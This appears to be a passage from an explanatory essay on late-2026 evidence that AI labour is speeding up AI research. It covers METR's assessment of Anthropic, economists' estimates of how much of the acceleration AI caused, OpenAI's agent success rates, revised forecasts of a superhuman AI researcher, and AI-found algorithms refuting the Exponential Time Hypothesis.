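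Progress on an index can speed up without any automation of research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the 2026 acceleration is in addition to that one. It is impossible to tell from the index alone whether AI labour or another new method caused the 2026 acceleration, and Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI.

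In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, tries to infer how much faster the researchers were working. Capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute. If algorithms supplied half to two thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result. She assumes an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labour and experiments, so labour has to grow by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the figure to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

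The agreement doesn't confirm an elasticity of 1. An elasticity of 0.71 with equal weights fits the staff's reports just as well, since labour would then have to grow about 11-fold to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The result would count against an elasticity of 0.5, at which algorithms could improve at most twice as fast, but only if the compute for experiments had not grown unusually quickly.

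Tadepalli argues that research compute had probably grown too. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, a company has good reason to triple the compute for their experiments as well. In Greenblatt's formula, the two increases together triple the speed of software progress, whereas the extra labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast. Splitting the acceleration in proportion to the formula's exponents attributes 44% of the total to AI (55% of the 80% that METR attributed to it) and 36% to research compute. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, which leaves research compute.

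This division depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips for research. An AI-written summary of the post, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), says AI would deserve the full 80% if each doubling of research compute raised the cost of the next unit about 2.5-fold. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who was no longer held up by writing code and was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". That fits the view that compute becomes the limit as labour gets cheap, although this researcher was also limited by ideas.

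METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. The finding also applies to a company that can keep buying chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic had to manage with the chips it already owns.

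Forecasters had expected less acceleration than this. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic was more cautious than METR about what had already happened. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

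### What OpenAI's agents could do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how many of the research tasks given to the company's agents they completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), the agents did best at checks on training runs, succeeding at 79% of them, and worst at writing the code that runs finished models, failing at 75% of those tasks.

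These figures don't mean that AI did 46% of OpenAI's research, because people chose which tasks to hand over and still had to find the failures. The uneven results matter because research depends on a series of different tasks. Tadepalli's October model treats these tasks as complements, so the ones that only people can do limit overall progress, however many chips a company has.

The agents failed most often at improving the code that runs models. Such improvements could help ease a compute limit, because they let a company get more work out of the chips it has.

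The agents themselves already used substantial compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen puts the figure for the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. So although AI labour can be much cheaper than human labour for a given task, companies are buying so much of it that it competes with experiments for chips.

### The November forecasts

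METR's estimate changed some forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the acceleration METR attributed to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

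The update mostly follows from METR's result, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. It also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. With Tadepalli's figure of 44%, the factor is about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast 18 days before Tadepalli's post.

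The difference matters a great deal for a software explosion, but it may not matter much if companies can keep adding chips, since AI and new hardware would go on speeding up research together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published before METR's assessment, calls the evidence on compute limits mixed. It judges that the gains from automation were not yet large enough for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

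### Buying insight with compute

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought researchers lacked ideas that no amount of hardware would supply. A result from October 2026 complicates his view, because a company with enough compute can now train a system that finds ideas people have missed.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^*n* steps. Better methods had reduced this to roughly 1.31^*n*, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth in the worst case. For more than twenty years, computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

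OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in work released on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's proof came with a computer-checked version, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

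This is the best recent evidence for one part of Yudkowsky's view. A very large improvement existed, although experts had studied the problem for decades and most of them believed there was no such improvement. The simpler proofs suggest that people could have understood the answer much earlier if someone had thought of it. Christiano's argument that crowded fields leave few large gains applies less well here, because theoretical computer science has never attracted nearly as much money as AI does.

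The discovery gave neither company much of a lead. Each found an algorithm within weeks of the other, and outsiders soon improved on the proofs. Both companies had trained very capable models on large amounts of compute, so the insight came from groups that already had the hardware rather than from a small team with a desktop computer.

The theorem also doesn't imply that AI will soon train on far less compute, because training a language model isn't a matter of solving 3-SAT. Even for 3-SAT, the theorem describes how the number of steps grows as problems get very large, and a method whose steps grow more slowly can still be useless in practice. Suppose a hypothetical new method takes 2^(10*n*/log₂*n*) steps. It beats 1.31^*n* only when there are more than about 53 million variables, and by then either method needs more than 2^(20 million) steps. Programs that solve 3-SAT in industry already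 handle some very large problems by exploiting patterns in them, which a worst-case theorem doesn't describe.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to abundant AI labour because a computer can check a finished proof without training a model. Many AIs can therefore pursue different ideas and find out which ones worked. Someone with a new way to train a language model usually has to train one to see whether the method works. Some AI research is more like mathematics. For example, a program can often confirm that a faster way of doing a calculation gives the same results as the original. AIs could make rapid progress on such problems even if the need for experiments slows them elsewhere.

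The known practical gains of this kind are much smaller than the theoretical one. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. It would take 69 savings of that size to halve the training time. AIs may have found better improvements since, but a company would have good reason to keep them secret. Anthropic said the information it removed from METR's assessment "could accelerate other AI developers".
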